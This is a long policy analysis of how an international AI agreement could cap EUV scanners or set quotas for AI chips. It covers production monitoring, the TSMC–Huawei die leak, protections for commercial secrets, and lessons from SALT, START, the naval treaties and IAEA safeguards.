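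Forecasts differ on how fast China's EUV technology will improve. Langdao Silex promises a commercial light source in three to five years. Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that experts doubt China can build a viable EUV scanner within the next decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, says he has yet to hear of anyone using the DUV machine China announced several years ago in mass production. Patel is more optimistic and expects China to have working EUV scanners by 2030, but not many. ASML took five to seven years to get from a working machine to mass production.

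Even under the more optimistic forecast, Chinese scanners could not weaken an EUV cap much for several years. The agreement should still define an EUV scanner by the light it uses rather than by who made it, so that the cap covers Chinese machines as soon as they work.

### Whether restrictions speed up substitutes

Critics of export controls argue that denying a country scanners makes it build its own. Sanne van der Lugt, a researcher affiliated with the Leiden Asia Centre, told Sterling that American controls "successfully created a business case for Chinese lithography". Chinese chipmakers would normally reject a slower domestic machine, but they may accept one if they expect to lose foreign machines or servicing for them. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, has made a similar argument against the MATCH Act, the US bill that would tighten controls on DUV sales (Zhang 2026, *ASML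 calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML has an obvious interest in the matter, since it expects about a fifth of its 2026 sales to come from China.

CNAS replies that the Chinese government has pursued independence in chips for more than a decade and will continue whatever Washington does. It argues that restrictions would slow this work by making China's limited number of lithography engineers spend more time keeping old machines running.

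Both sides are probably partly right. Van der Lugt's point about demand is convincing and fits the rush to produce DUV scanners. But demand does not solve the engineering problems quickly. China has been unable to buy EUV scanners since 2019, which is about as strong an incentive as it could have, and seven years later the best light source it has shown in public is one-fortieth as powerful as ASML's.

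The CNAS reply works less well for a worldwide cap. Chinese leaders may already be as determined as they can be, but companies in the United States, Japan and South Korea currently have little reason to replace ASML. A cap that didn't count alternatives to ASML's machines would give them a reason. Elon Musk already favours a different kind of EUV light source, a free-electron laser, which ASML sees no reason to try. Nikon and Canon, which lost most of the DUV market to ASML, might see an opportunity to sell better DUV machines.

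A cap could also weaken China's motive to build its own scanners if it came with access to accelerators, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty proposes. Chinese AI companies would then need SMIC's expensive chips less, although the government might still want its own scanners in case the agreement collapsed. That motive would matter more the longer the cap lasted. Patel declines to forecast as far as 2035, but sees no reason China couldn't have largely caught up in chipmaking by then if AI develops slowly enough.

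## Whether production monitoring would catch undeclared AI chips

A quota on AI chips would not depend on how fast scanners improve, but inspectors would need to know how many AI chips each plant actually makes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that fewer than 20 plants fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, which is a manageable number.

### Following the wafers

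Inspectors could start with records that chipmakers already keep. A fab's software logs each batch of wafers when it enters the line and at every machine after that, so the records show how many wafers the fab started, finished and scrapped. A tester then touches each die with fine probes and produces a map of the wafer that marks the working dies. The packaging plant uses this map to pick the dies it needs, and keeps its own log of packages started, failed and finished. Memory makers keep delivery records for the HBM stacks.

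Any of these companies could falsify its records, so inspectors would need physical evidence too. *Mechanisms to Verify* proposes cameras in the plants and interviews with employees. Inspectors would check that a plant has the capacity it declares and makes nothing unauthorised. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests taking sample chips from the line, including half-finished ones, to check for the security features an agreement requires. The same samples could show whether a wafer's pattern matches its paperwork.

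Each finished accelerator could also carry a unique number, which inspectors would check again at the data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify* estimates that such checks would take less than a year to set up. The numbers would not help inspectors find a chip that was never registered, but an accelerator found anywhere without a registered number would be strong evidence of a violation.

### How a false yield hides working chips

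A material balance is a check that a plant's inputs equal its declared outputs, stocks and losses, within measurement error. For a fab with no change in its stocks,

dies on finished wafers = working dies shipped + faulty dies

Suppose a fab finishes 10,000 wafers in a quarter, each with room for 60 large AI dies. 80% of the dies work, but the fab declares a yield of 75%.

| | Declared | Actual |
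|---|---|---|
| Dies on finished wafers | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Working dies | 450,000 | 480,000 |
| Faulty dies | 150,000 | 120,000 |
| Working dies left out of the records | 0 | 30,000 |

The declared figures add up. Inspectors who could estimate the yield only to within five percentage points would have no grounds to object, especially on a new process, where yields can change from month to month. Across the roughly 400,000 wafers that the four largest AI chip designers used in 2025, the same error would be enough to hide 1.2 million dies.

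Guards at the gate might not notice the missing dies either. A bare 800-square-millimetre die weighs about 1.5 grams, so all 30,000 would weigh about 45 kilograms.

Inspectors could do better by asking for the faulty dies. The fab in the example has declared 150,000 but has only 120,000, so it would have to make up the difference with working dies or with scrap from somewhere else. If it used working dies, a fifth of the pile would work. An inspector who tested 20 dies at random would have only about a 1% chance of finding none:

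0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012

A "faulty" die may still work. Designers often switch off a die's few bad sections and sell it, and a die that fails Nvidia's standard might still be useful to someone who can't buy a better one. The agreement would need its own definition of a faulty die, or a rule that the fab must crush every reject in front of inspectors.

### What separate companies' records add

A hidden die is of little use until someone packages it, usually with HBM. Suppose each accelerator needs one die and six stacks. The declared 450,000 dies would use 2.7 million stacks, and the hidden 30,000 would need another 180,000. Stacks are finished products that one company invoices and another receives, so counting them should be much easier than estimating a yield. If the count were accurate to 0.5%, the most that could go missing would be

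0.005 × 2,700,000 = 13,500 stacks, or enough for 2,250 accelerators

Matching the records would therefore reduce the number of accelerators the fab could hide each quarter from 30,000 to about 2,250, or 9,000 a year. That is 0.5% of declared output, too little to undermine a quota meant to slow the whole industry. But it would matter under an agreement that bans small clusters, because 9,000 accelerators could fit in a data centre that inspectors might struggle to find.

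The packaging plant could also cheat by overstating its failure rate. If it reported that 4% of packages had failed when the true figure was 3%, it could divert 4,500 accelerators with their memory already attached, and the HBM records would still match. To catch this, inspectors would also have to see the failed packages.

All of this assumes the companies don't coordinate their lies. TSMC and the memory makers are based in three countries, so a conspiracy would probably need help from several governments. Coordination would be easier in China, where Huawei controls firms that make materials, equipment, memory and advanced logic, as well as firms that design chips, according to *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024). Matching records prove much less when one group controls both the supplier and the customer, so inspectors in China would have to rely more on cameras, samples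 and their own counts.

Inspectors would also have to treat connected buildings as a single plant, because a material balance for one building would be worthless if wafers could leave it halfway through production. Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC buildings joined by a "wafer bridge", an overhead track that can carry wafers between them automatically. US rules restrict equipment sales to one building but let the other import many tools because it supposedly makes only older chips. Patel and colleagues clearly think that wafers or tools move between the two, but they don't show it.

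### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

In the best real test of these ideas, the count was probably correct. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of US sanctions. In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator and found a component made by TSMC, according to Li, in *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns*. TSMC said it had alerted the US government after receiving a suspicious order for a similar chip.

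The customer was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency-mining equipment. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* reports that TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied direct business with Huawei.

Estimates of the quantity vary. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* reports that government officials told the think tank CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei now had all of them. That would be enough for a million of the later Ascend 910C chips, which use two dies each. TrendForce's *TSMC Could Face $1B+ Penalty in U.S. Probe over Chips* (2025) cites analysts who estimate that there were nearly 3 million matching chips, though some of those may not have reached Huawei.

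Outsiders at first thought the leak was much smaller. In October 2024, Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei had obtained "thousands" of wafers through Sophgo and other designers, which they called a low volume compared with its production in China. At 50 working dies per wafer, 2 million dies would take 40,000 wafers.

A material balance would not have exposed any of this, because TSMC presumably knew how many wafers it had made for Sophgo and its books would have balanced. TSMC did not establish what the chip was for or who would end up with it. It had manufactured the original Ascend 910, so it was unusually well placed to spot the resemblance, although contracts can forbid a foundry to analyse a customer's design.

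This was partly a failure of monitoring, since nobody followed the dies after they left TSMC. Resident inspectors with the right to compare designs would have had a good chance of catching it early. Even if they hadn't recognised the design, they could have asked Sophgo to show them the finished products, and Sophgo would have had trouble showing them 2 million.

The rules and incentives were also weak. A foundry could largely accept its customer's description of a chip, and it earned money on every wafer. The US government can fine a company up to twice the value of unauthorised transactions, but the fine comes after the chips have shipped. Reuters' sources expected TSMC to face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

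### Enforcement since then

The US responded with a 2025 rule that presumes many advanced chips to be controlled AI chips. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* says foundries must collect information from designers, verify it and report it to the Bureau of Industry and Security, and doubts that the Bureau has the capacity to enforce the system. The main source of information about an order is therefore the foundry, which also has the most to lose from refusing it.

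Political support has also been uneven. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce a related rule on AI exports. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, complained in August 2026 that the decision had left it unclear whether foundries still had to check some customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

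Under a rule in force since 19 November, foundries now have fewer ways to overcome the presumption for designers the Bureau has not approved or authorised (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*). Within days, TSMC had reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*). The rule covers processes as old as 16 nm, so the pause threatens supplies of chips for phones, televisions and cars. An international quota that treated every doubtful chip as an AI chip could also disrupt supplies of ordinary chips, at least until inspectors had cleared them.

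Checks after a sale can be slow. The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, in 2024 over possible violations of export controls. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and visited Megaspeed in June, according to a statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026). The criminal investigation is still open. If inspectors tracked each accelerator from the packaging plant to its data centre, they would not need to reconstruct its route from sales records a year later.

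### Redesigned chips and stockpiled memory

Other well-known gaps in the export controls had little to do with counting chips. Nvidia stayed within the 2022 US performance limits by selling China the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower connections between chips, until the government tightened the rules. More inspectors would have made no difference, because the chips were legal and sold openly.

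The Chinese memory maker CXMT benefited from a change in the rules. The 2022 controls covered its advanced DRAM, but according to Patel and colleagues, in 2023 a new method of measuring the chip's features moved the same process just outside the limit. CXMT also renamed the process from 17 or 18.5 nm to 19 nm. An inspector with a microscope could have measured the features but would still have had to apply the official formula.

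The rush to buy HBM around the December 2024 controls was a problem of timing. Epoch AI values the 7 million stacks that Samsung shipped to Chinese customers at about $1.4 billion, and they would supply more than a million accelerators at six stacks per accelerator. A resident inspector at Samsung could have recorded every stack but would have had no authority to block the shipments. Governments could prevent a similar rush by freezing shipments on the day they announce a quota, or by counting recent purchases against it.

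Huawei appears to have combined dies from TSMC with HBM bought before the controls. CSIS reported that Huawei had stockpiled enough HBM for more than a year of production, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025). In October 2025 TechInsights found TSMC dies and an older type of HBM in samples of the Ascend 910C, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). The check in the worked example above, which matches dies against HBM deliveries, therefore fails if the cheater already has a large stockpile of memory.

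### What public information can find

Analysts can trace most frontier AI chips without entering a factory. Epoch AI estimated that the world had 20.2 million of these chips and traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the remaining 4.5 million into about 1.12 million in China and 3.36 million with other owners, some of them small companies that Epoch AI could identify and some unknown. They conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

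Finding the chips themselves is harder. Epoch AI identified data centres that house only 15% of the total, about 3 million chips, although it looked only for large sites and a broader search would find more. An inspector who knows that a company owns 100,000 accelerators can ask to see them, but can't tell from that number whether they are where the company says.

The total is also an estimate, based largely on sales of known products. A chip that a foundry makes under a false description may be missing from it. Public information is therefore good for setting a rough opening inventory and deciding whom to question, but it would be a poor way to enforce a quota, since the chips without a known owner could equal several per cent of the world's stock.

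### What companies would have to reveal

Resident inspectors could learn things that chipmakers guard closely. A process recipe gives the materials, temperatures and timings that a competitor would need to copy a chip. Yields indicate how mature a process is and what each chip costs to make. TSMC also holds designs from customers that compete with one another, so one leak could hurt several companies. Order volumes are valuable too, because an inspector who saw the dies being made would know before Nvidia's investors roughly how many accelerators the company was going to sell.

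Governments would also worry about what inspectors could learn. Patel and colleagues say that engineers in Chinese fabs often set up a domestic machine beside a foreign one and run the same experiments on both, to learn from the foreign machine's data. TSMC would not want Chinese inspectors to bring home similar data from Taiwan. China would expect American inspectors to report which foreign tools SMIC had managed to buy, and Washington could use that list to write new sanctions.

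The openness that would prove a state's compliance may also make the state less secure. Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff in *Verification for International AI Governance*, and treat it as the central political problem for some AI agreements.

Confidentiality is less of a problem for counting chips because no part of the material balance requires a manufacturing recipe. The yield matters a great deal if inspectors look only at the fab, but much less if they can count HBM stacks, finished packages and failed packages. An agreement could therefore put its strictest checks in the packaging plants and give inspectors only limited access to the fabs. Order volumes would be the hardest secret to keep, because they are close to what the quota limits.

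### Ways to protect secrets

Managed access could start soonest, since it requires negotiation rather than new technology. A company would let inspectors see what they need to answer a particular question and conceal the rest. They might read a machine's wafer counter, for example, but not its settings. A company could use confidentiality as an excuse to refuse a request, so the agreement should specify the consequences of refusing. The production halt in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would discourage frivolous refusals.

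Sealed instruments would let fewer people see sensitive information. A sealed box with a camera and counter at the end of a packaging line could report only the number of packages. The company would worry that the box recorded more, while inspectors would worry that the company had tampered with it. Each side could take apart some of a batch of identical boxes, and the one to install could be chosen at random. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that such equipment need only reveal tampering, as the seals at nuclear facilities do, because making it tamper-proof against a government is unrealistic. Cameras, counters and seals already exist, but developing a box that both the United States and China trust would probably take longer than building the device itself.

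Neutral inspectors, perhaps from countries without advanced fabs, would ease fears that a rival would use inspections to spy, but they would need to understand a specialised industry. *Mechanisms to Verify* estimates that only hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication. Most of those who know fabs well have presumably worked for the companies they would inspect, or for a competitor. The inspectorate could hire retired engineers and bar them from returning to the industry for some years, though it would have to pay them well.

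Cryptographic records could let companies disclose less. Every day a company would send the inspectorate a short code calculated from its production log. The code reveals nothing about the log, but if the company later changed an entry, the log would produce a different code. Inspectors would pick a few entries at random and ask to see them. Other standard cryptographic methods can check whether SK Hynix's deliveries match TSMC's receipts without disclosing either number.

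The mathematics for this is ready, but companies would have to adapt their software and agree on common formats. Cryptography also can't verify that an entry was true when it was made. If TSMC had recorded every Sophgo wafer this way, the description of the chip would still have been false.

More ambitious schemes would take longer. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre, verified by both rival states, that could analyse secret data and release only the conclusion. They think it could be working within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Although they designed it to check how countries use AI, it could also compare the full records of fabs, packaging plants and memory makers.

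*Hardware-Level Governance* warns that the technologies most useful for treaties tend to be the least mature. It cites an estimate that meters inside AI chips would need 18 months to 4 years of development and another 4 years to become widespread. But those meters would measure what a chip does after installation. Inspectors could begin counting packages and HBM stacks without the meters, in person, with cameras and from the companies' own records.

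## What arms control shows about limiting launchers, ships and materials

When the United States and the Soviet Union first limited their long-range nuclear missiles, in 1972, they counted launchers rather than warheads because satellites could see only the launchers. A cap on scanners would involve a similar tradeoff, since scanners are easy to count but indicate the amount of AI computing power only roughly, much as launchers indicated the number of warheads.

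### Launchers barely grew while warheads doubled

The 1972 SALT I agreement limited the United States to its 1,054 silos for intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union to 1,618, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. It also capped submarine launch tubes at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, but it did not cover bombers.

Under SALT I, the United States and the Soviet Union each used its own satellites to check the other's compliance and promised not to hide anything from the other's satellites (Nuclear Threat Initiative, *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*). The Soviet government rejected inspections because it feared espionage, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). That left the two governments little choice but to limit things that satellites could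 count.

American engineers, meanwhile, had learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. The table combines land-based and submarine-launched missiles, using yearly counts from Norris and Cochran's *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1946-1989*.

| | US, 1972 | US, 1979 | Soviet Union, 1972 | Soviet Union, 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers | 1,710 | 1,710 | 2,050 | 2,391 |
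| Warheads on those missiles | 4,028 | 7,232 | 2,005 | 6,003 |
| Warheads per launcher | 2.4 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

Together the two countries had 9% more launchers in 1979 than in 1972 and more than twice as many warheads. The Soviet launcher count rose partly because the agreement let Moscow finish submarines it was already building. The Soviet warhead figures may be somewhat high, because Norris and Cochran generally assume full loads.

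This growth began before SALT I. The United States put its first multiple-warhead missiles on alert in 1970, and the agreement still allowed both countries to add warheads to their missiles. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger 2016) recounts that Gerard Smith, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had warned in 1969 that leaving some weapons out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, was confident that the United States would keep its lead in warheads anyway. It did for the rest of the decade, but its lead in missile warheads shrank from about 2,000 to 1,200, and each country faced far more warheads than before.

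Timing also mattered. According to *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia entry, the talks could have opened in autumn 1968 but began a year later, and the United States successfully tested multiple warheads in the meantime. Negotiators might have found it easier to ban a weapon that neither side had yet tested. ASML's 1,000-watt light source is now at a comparable stage.

SALT I allowed each side to modernise its missiles but not to enlarge a silo by more than 10–15%. This rule did little to limit warheads. During the 1970s the Soviet Union retired many single-warhead SS-11 missiles and deployed SS-19s, most of which carried up to six warheads.

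SALT I put no limit on bombers, yet neither country shifted to them in the 1970s. The number of American bomber weapons fell from 3,845 to 3,568 between 1972 and 1979, and the Soviet number stayed at 568. Adding warheads to existing missiles was presumably a cheaper way to increase firepower. The SALT II agreement of 1979 limited multiple warheads only moderately, according to Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*.

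### START I sent inspectors to count warheads

The START I treaty, which took effect in December 1994, limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 "accountable" warheads, with no more than 4,900 of them on missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance*. In 1989, by Norris and Cochran's count, the United States had 7,592 warheads on missiles and the Soviet Union had 10,092. The treaty therefore required cutting missile warheads by about a third on the American side and about half on the Soviet side, and both sides met the 2001 deadline.

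The treaty attributed a number of warheads to each type of missile, and inspectors checked that individual missiles did not carry more, which satellites could not have verified. The two governments also exchanged a full list of their missiles, bombers and related sites every six months. In the first seven years, the United States carried out 335 inspections and Russia 243. American monitors could also watch the exits of Russian plants that made mobile missiles. According to Baker, such monitoring involved a team of 30 people living and working beside the plant.

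Even so, an "accountable" warhead was not quite a real one. The treaty counted each of the first 150 American bombers with cruise missiles as carrying 10, although each could carry 20:

allowed: 150 × 20 = 3,000

counted: 150 × 10 = 1,500

A bomber that carried only bombs or short-range missiles counted as a single warhead, so a country could deploy significantly more than 6,000 actual warheads, according to the Heritage Foundation's *New START*. Later, the rules overcounted. In July 2009 they attributed over 5,900 warheads to the United States, while the Pentagon put the number below 2,200, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019). The rules assumed that missiles carried a full load of warheads, and many no longer did. An agreement that gave every scanner a fixed speed rating could become inaccurate in the same way.

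New START, which followed in 2011, stopped using this method for missiles. Each side had to state how many warheads each missile carried, and inspectors could check. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, there were 18 inspections a year, and ten of them could each verify data that had needed two visits under START I. The treaty also ended the monitoring at missile plants. The Heritage Foundation criticised that loss, but Baker cites reports that the monitoring was expensive and not very useful.

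The more precise treaty needed fewer visits but let inspectors see more on each one. AI chip inspectors might likewise learn more from opening a few crates of rejected chip packages than from standing at every factory gate.

### The naval treaty moved shipbuilding to cruisers

Fifty years before SALT I, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy by total tonnage rather than by number of ships. For carriers, the limits were 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 81,000 for Japan, and 60,000 each for France and Italy, according to a U.S. Navy history.

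The treaty had no inspectors. Governments told one another what they were building, and a battleship spent years in a shipyard where foreigners could easily see it. But governments had to agree how to measure a ship, as the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018) notes. Britain's Kent-class cruisers displaced roughly 10,000 tons by the standard measure and more than 14,000 fully loaded.

The Washington Naval Treaty's limit on battleships worked. Most of the signatories scrapped large numbers of them, and the treaty effectively stopped new construction for a decade, according to Pen & Sword Books' *Warships After Washington*. But the treaty limited only the size of cruisers, to 10,000 tons each, and not their number, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*.

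Navies built up to that maximum, so "the ceiling had become the floor", in the words of StMU Research Scholars, a student history site. The American Pensacola class displaced just under 10,000 tons and carried ten 8-inch guns, and Britain completed 13 ships of its County class, including the Kents. Chip designers could likewise aim for performance just below the minimum that a quota covers.

The treaty also allowed navies to convert some unfinished battleships and battle cruisers into aircraft carriers. Japan converted Akagi and Kaga, which later took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. The negotiators had concentrated on the most important ships of 1922, but carriers had become more important by 1941.

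A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, closed part of the gap. It limited the United States and Britain to 150,000 tons of destroyers each, and all three main naval powers to 52,700 tons of submarines each. It also capped the size and gun calibre of destroyers so that nobody could build a larger warship and call it a destroyer, according to EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*. Limits on cruisers were harder to agree on because the three navies used them differently. Negotiators trying to define an AI chip would face a similar dispute if one country relied on large accelerators and another on clusters of smaller chips.

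The shift to cruisers weakened the Washington Naval Treaty less than extra warheads weakened SALT I. A cruiser was a poor replacement for a battleship, but each warhead on a missile carrying several could still destroy a city.

### Nuclear safeguards track a material with civilian uses

Nuclear safeguards are the closest precedent for AI chips because many countries need uranium for electricity, whereas missile silos have no civilian use. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the accounts of each declared facility. The treaty doesn't cap how much uranium a country may use in its power stations, and inspectors only have to establish that none of it has gone missing.

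The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) bases its nuclear safeguards on an estimate of how much material a country would need for one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. Critics say a bomb could take considerably less. For the most sensitive materials, the IAEA aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting a loss of that size. It inspects every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, so that it can discover missing material before anyone could finish a weapon with it.

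Random sampling makes such a target affordable. If a plant had removed material from 5% of a large number of containers, an inspector who tested 45 at random would have about a 90% chance of picking at least one of them:

1 − 0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 0.90

Inspectors also measure many containers roughly, to catch large thefts from a few of them, and measure a sample precisely, to catch small thefts spread across many. At some plants, the operator must declare certain deliveries when they arrive and hold them for a set time, in case an inspector arrives unannounced. A packaging plant could do the same with HBM deliveries.

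Measurement error still limits what a material balance can detect. A plant that handled 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1% could lose 80 kilograms, ten times the amount the IAEA wants to catch, without an obvious discrepancy. Cameras and seals help to detect losses that the balance misses, as they would in a chip plant with an uncertain yield.

The worst failure of safeguards came in the early 1990s, when Iraq nearly built nuclear weapons at secret sites while inspectors were checking its declared ones. Governments responded by negotiating Additional Protocols, which let the IAEA request access to almost any location, often with 24 hours' notice. More than half of the treaty's members without nuclear weapons have adopted one. Baker finds no known major failure of safeguards where a protocol applies, but adds that inspectors still depend on tips from national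 intelligence agencies to find secret sites.

All of this is fairly cheap. The IAEA's verification budget for 2022 was about $150 million, less than the price of one EUV scanner.

### How a countable limit loses its grip

The two ways around a limit can be written as one equation:

total output = counted objects × output per object + output from uncounted objects

A cap on objects limits only their number. Under SALT I, the superpowers put more warheads on each launcher, and under the Washington treaty, navies built more of the ships that the treaty did not count. Which response a cap produces seems to depend on cost. The superpowers did not expand their bomber fleets in the 1970s, though SALT I left bombers uncapped, because adding warheads to missiles was cheaper. A navy that had used up its battleship tonnage, however, could not add guns to the same ship for free.

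Both routes would be open under a cap on EUV scanners. Chips made entirely with DUV scanners are like the cruisers, since they cost more to produce and perform worse. Faster EUV scanners are closer to extra warheads, since the chips they print are just as good and fabs want the speed anyway. Faster scanners would therefore probably undermine a cap on machines before DUV production did. Limiting the number of EUV passes instead would require data from inside the fabs.

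START I and New START involved the same trade-off. Each came closer to counting real warheads but required governments to show rivals things that SALT I had let them hide. The London treaty could be more precise without inspectors only because destroyers and submarines, like battleships, were hard to build in secret. AI chips, like warheads, are easier to make in secret, so a precise quota would require inspectors inside the plants.

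### Where the comparison fails

These treaties offer little evidence about precision in the sense used for chip caps, because freezing the number of missile silos deprived no consumer of anything, while freezing the number of scanners could leave someone without a cheap phone. Safeguards do involve a civilian product, but they don't limit its quantity, so they resemble tracking AI chips more than capping them.

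The supply of scanners is much easier to control than the supply of missiles was. Each superpower built its own launchers, and SALT I had no mechanism for dealing with a violation. A country that broke a scanner cap would still depend on ASML. However, the cap would reduce ASML's sales, whereas no missile treaty took sales from a neutral supplier.

Chips also change faster than missiles did. The number of American warheads per launcher rose by about 80% in the seven years after SALT I, while Nvidia's accelerators improve by far more than 80% every two years. A rule for counting chips that ran for 15 years, as START I did, would be useless long before it expired.

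Finally, inspectors can detect uranium by its radiation, measure its enrichment in a laboratory, and wipe surfaces with a cloth to pick up particles that reveal secret work. An AI chip emits nothing distinctive when it is switched off, and a wiped cloth would not show that a room had once held a thousand chips. Chips are easier to account for in one way, because they come in whole units with serial numbers, whereas a thief can take a little plutonium from every container.

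Baker weighed many of these differences in 2023 and was cautiously optimistic. The study concerns rules for training AI on specialised chips, verified partly by mechanisms in the chips themselves, rather than a cap on production. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those governments managed in nuclear arms control. The preparation includes developing affordable ways to verify hardware without exposing secrets, and setting up a limited inspection system that governments could quickly expand.

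Later papers express less confidence that the tools will be ready. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* also draws on nuclear precedents, but it warns that its hardware-based methods may need more research and that nobody knows how well some of them would work in practice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published two years later, raises the same concern.

History supports Baker's advice to begin with a limited system. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones, and the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range missiles. This favours starting with a simple measure such as a scanner registry, as long as the agreement gives inspectors, from the outset, the right to enter fabs and packaging plants later. START I took effect 22 years after SALT I, long enough for Nvidia to release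 eleven generations of accelerators at a rate of one every two years.

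## Combining a scanner ceiling with a quota for AI chips

An agreement could include both a ceiling on scanners, which is fairly easy to check but can leave phone makers short of chips, and a quota on AI chips, which spares phone makers but puts inspectors inside the chip factories. Harack and colleagues argue for controls at several levels in general, because rules early in the supply chain can shape the industry powerfully but are too blunt to solve every problem, and later checks can partly confirm what happened earlier.

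Two published proposals would control both AI chips and the equipment that makes them, although neither sets a maximum number of scanners. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose giving each producing country or bloc a yearly quota of high-performance AI chips, which its manufacturers would need licences to produce. They take the idea partly from the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets production quotas for controlled drugs based on forecasts of legitimate use, and partly from OPEC, the oil producers' group. Chipmakers would log each batch of wafers in a tamper-proof digital ledger, and inspectors would compare the ledger with factory output and shipping data.

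The proposed equipment register would run alongside the quotas. Besides scanners, it would cover items such as masks, photoresists, process gases and memory-stacking tools, so an inspector could notice a fab that had bought far more photoresist than its declared wafers needed. A chipmaker that exceeded its quota or falsified its data could lose its licence and its access to lithography machines.

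The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* combines an optional limit on AI chips with tight control of equipment sales, but it leaves the status of scanners unclear. The United States and China can each veto sales, but only of equipment for AI chips, and an EUV scanner prints other chips too. If negotiators put all scanners under the veto, either country could refuse every sale, which would amount to a ceiling on scanners. If they exempted scanners bought to make phone chips, the buyer could later use them to make accelerators.

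Limits or records for scanners and AI chips could be combined in five main ways. A quota with a scanner audit is close to what Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, and closer still to a scheme that Baker described in 2023. A rule that idles scanners wherever inspectors can't work would extend the draft treaty. The other three seem to be only logical possibilities so far: a ceiling with a quota beneath it, designated fabs for AI chips, and a ceiling with capacity reserved for other products.

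### A ceiling with a quota beneath it

Suppose governments froze the world's stock at 314 scanners and also limited AI chips to 30 gigawatts a year. (The 30 is only an illustration.) At 2 million EUV passes per gigawatt, the AI chips would use 60 million of the roughly 186 million passes that the scanners can make in a year. Other products could use the remaining 126 million. If AI now takes about half of all passes, the others take about 93 million, so they could grow by a third before the ceiling restricted them:

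(126 − 93) / 93 ≈ 35%

The quota would therefore fix the main weakness of a ceiling. AI companies could still outbid phone makers for wafers, but they would not be allowed to use more than their 60 million passes. Some of the spare capacity would not suit other buyers, since a phone maker that wants 2 nm chips can't simply use an idle scanner on a 5 nm line. Even so, for some years the combination would be almost as precise as a quota alone.

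The ceiling would do little to slow AI during those years, because the quota would already be the tighter limit. Its main use would be to limit what happens if the agreement collapses. Chipmakers could then switch their other wafers to AI chips, and the amount they could make would depend on how many scanners they had. Under ASML's current plans the world would have about 724 scanners by the end of 2030. At today's speeds, the most that AI production could rise above the quota in a year would be

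with 314 scanners: 93 − 30 = 63 gigawatts

with 724 scanners: 214 − 30 = 184 gigawatts

Both figures are too high for the first year, because the HBM and packaging plants would have been built for a much smaller output. That is also a reason to limit packaging tools. But a country planning to leave could prepare spare packaging capacity faster than it could obtain 400 scanners.

### A quota with scanner records as an audit

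An agreement could instead let the number of scanners grow and use scanner records only to check the quota. Baker describes a system in which governments declare both their AI chips and the machines that make them. Baker meant to show that reliable chip accounts are possible using methods with precedents in nuclear arms control, and says the system isn't a policy recommendation.

Baker considers several ways to make chips in secret. A fab might declare its machines honestly but under-report their output, so inspectors would put instruments on the machines or their power supplies and track the fab's purchases of materials. A fab might also hide extra machines, so inspectors would compare the building with its plans to look for secret rooms. To find a secret fab, governments would rely on satellites, suppliers' sales records and short-notice inspections of suspicious sites.

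With meters on the scanners, inspectors could check whether a chipmaker's declared wafers account for the passes it used. Suppose the meters record 40 million passes in a year. The company declares 1 million AI wafers that took 20 passes each and 1.2 million other wafers that took 15 each:

explained: 1.0 × 20 + 1.2 × 15 = 38 million

unexplained: 40 − 38 = 2 million

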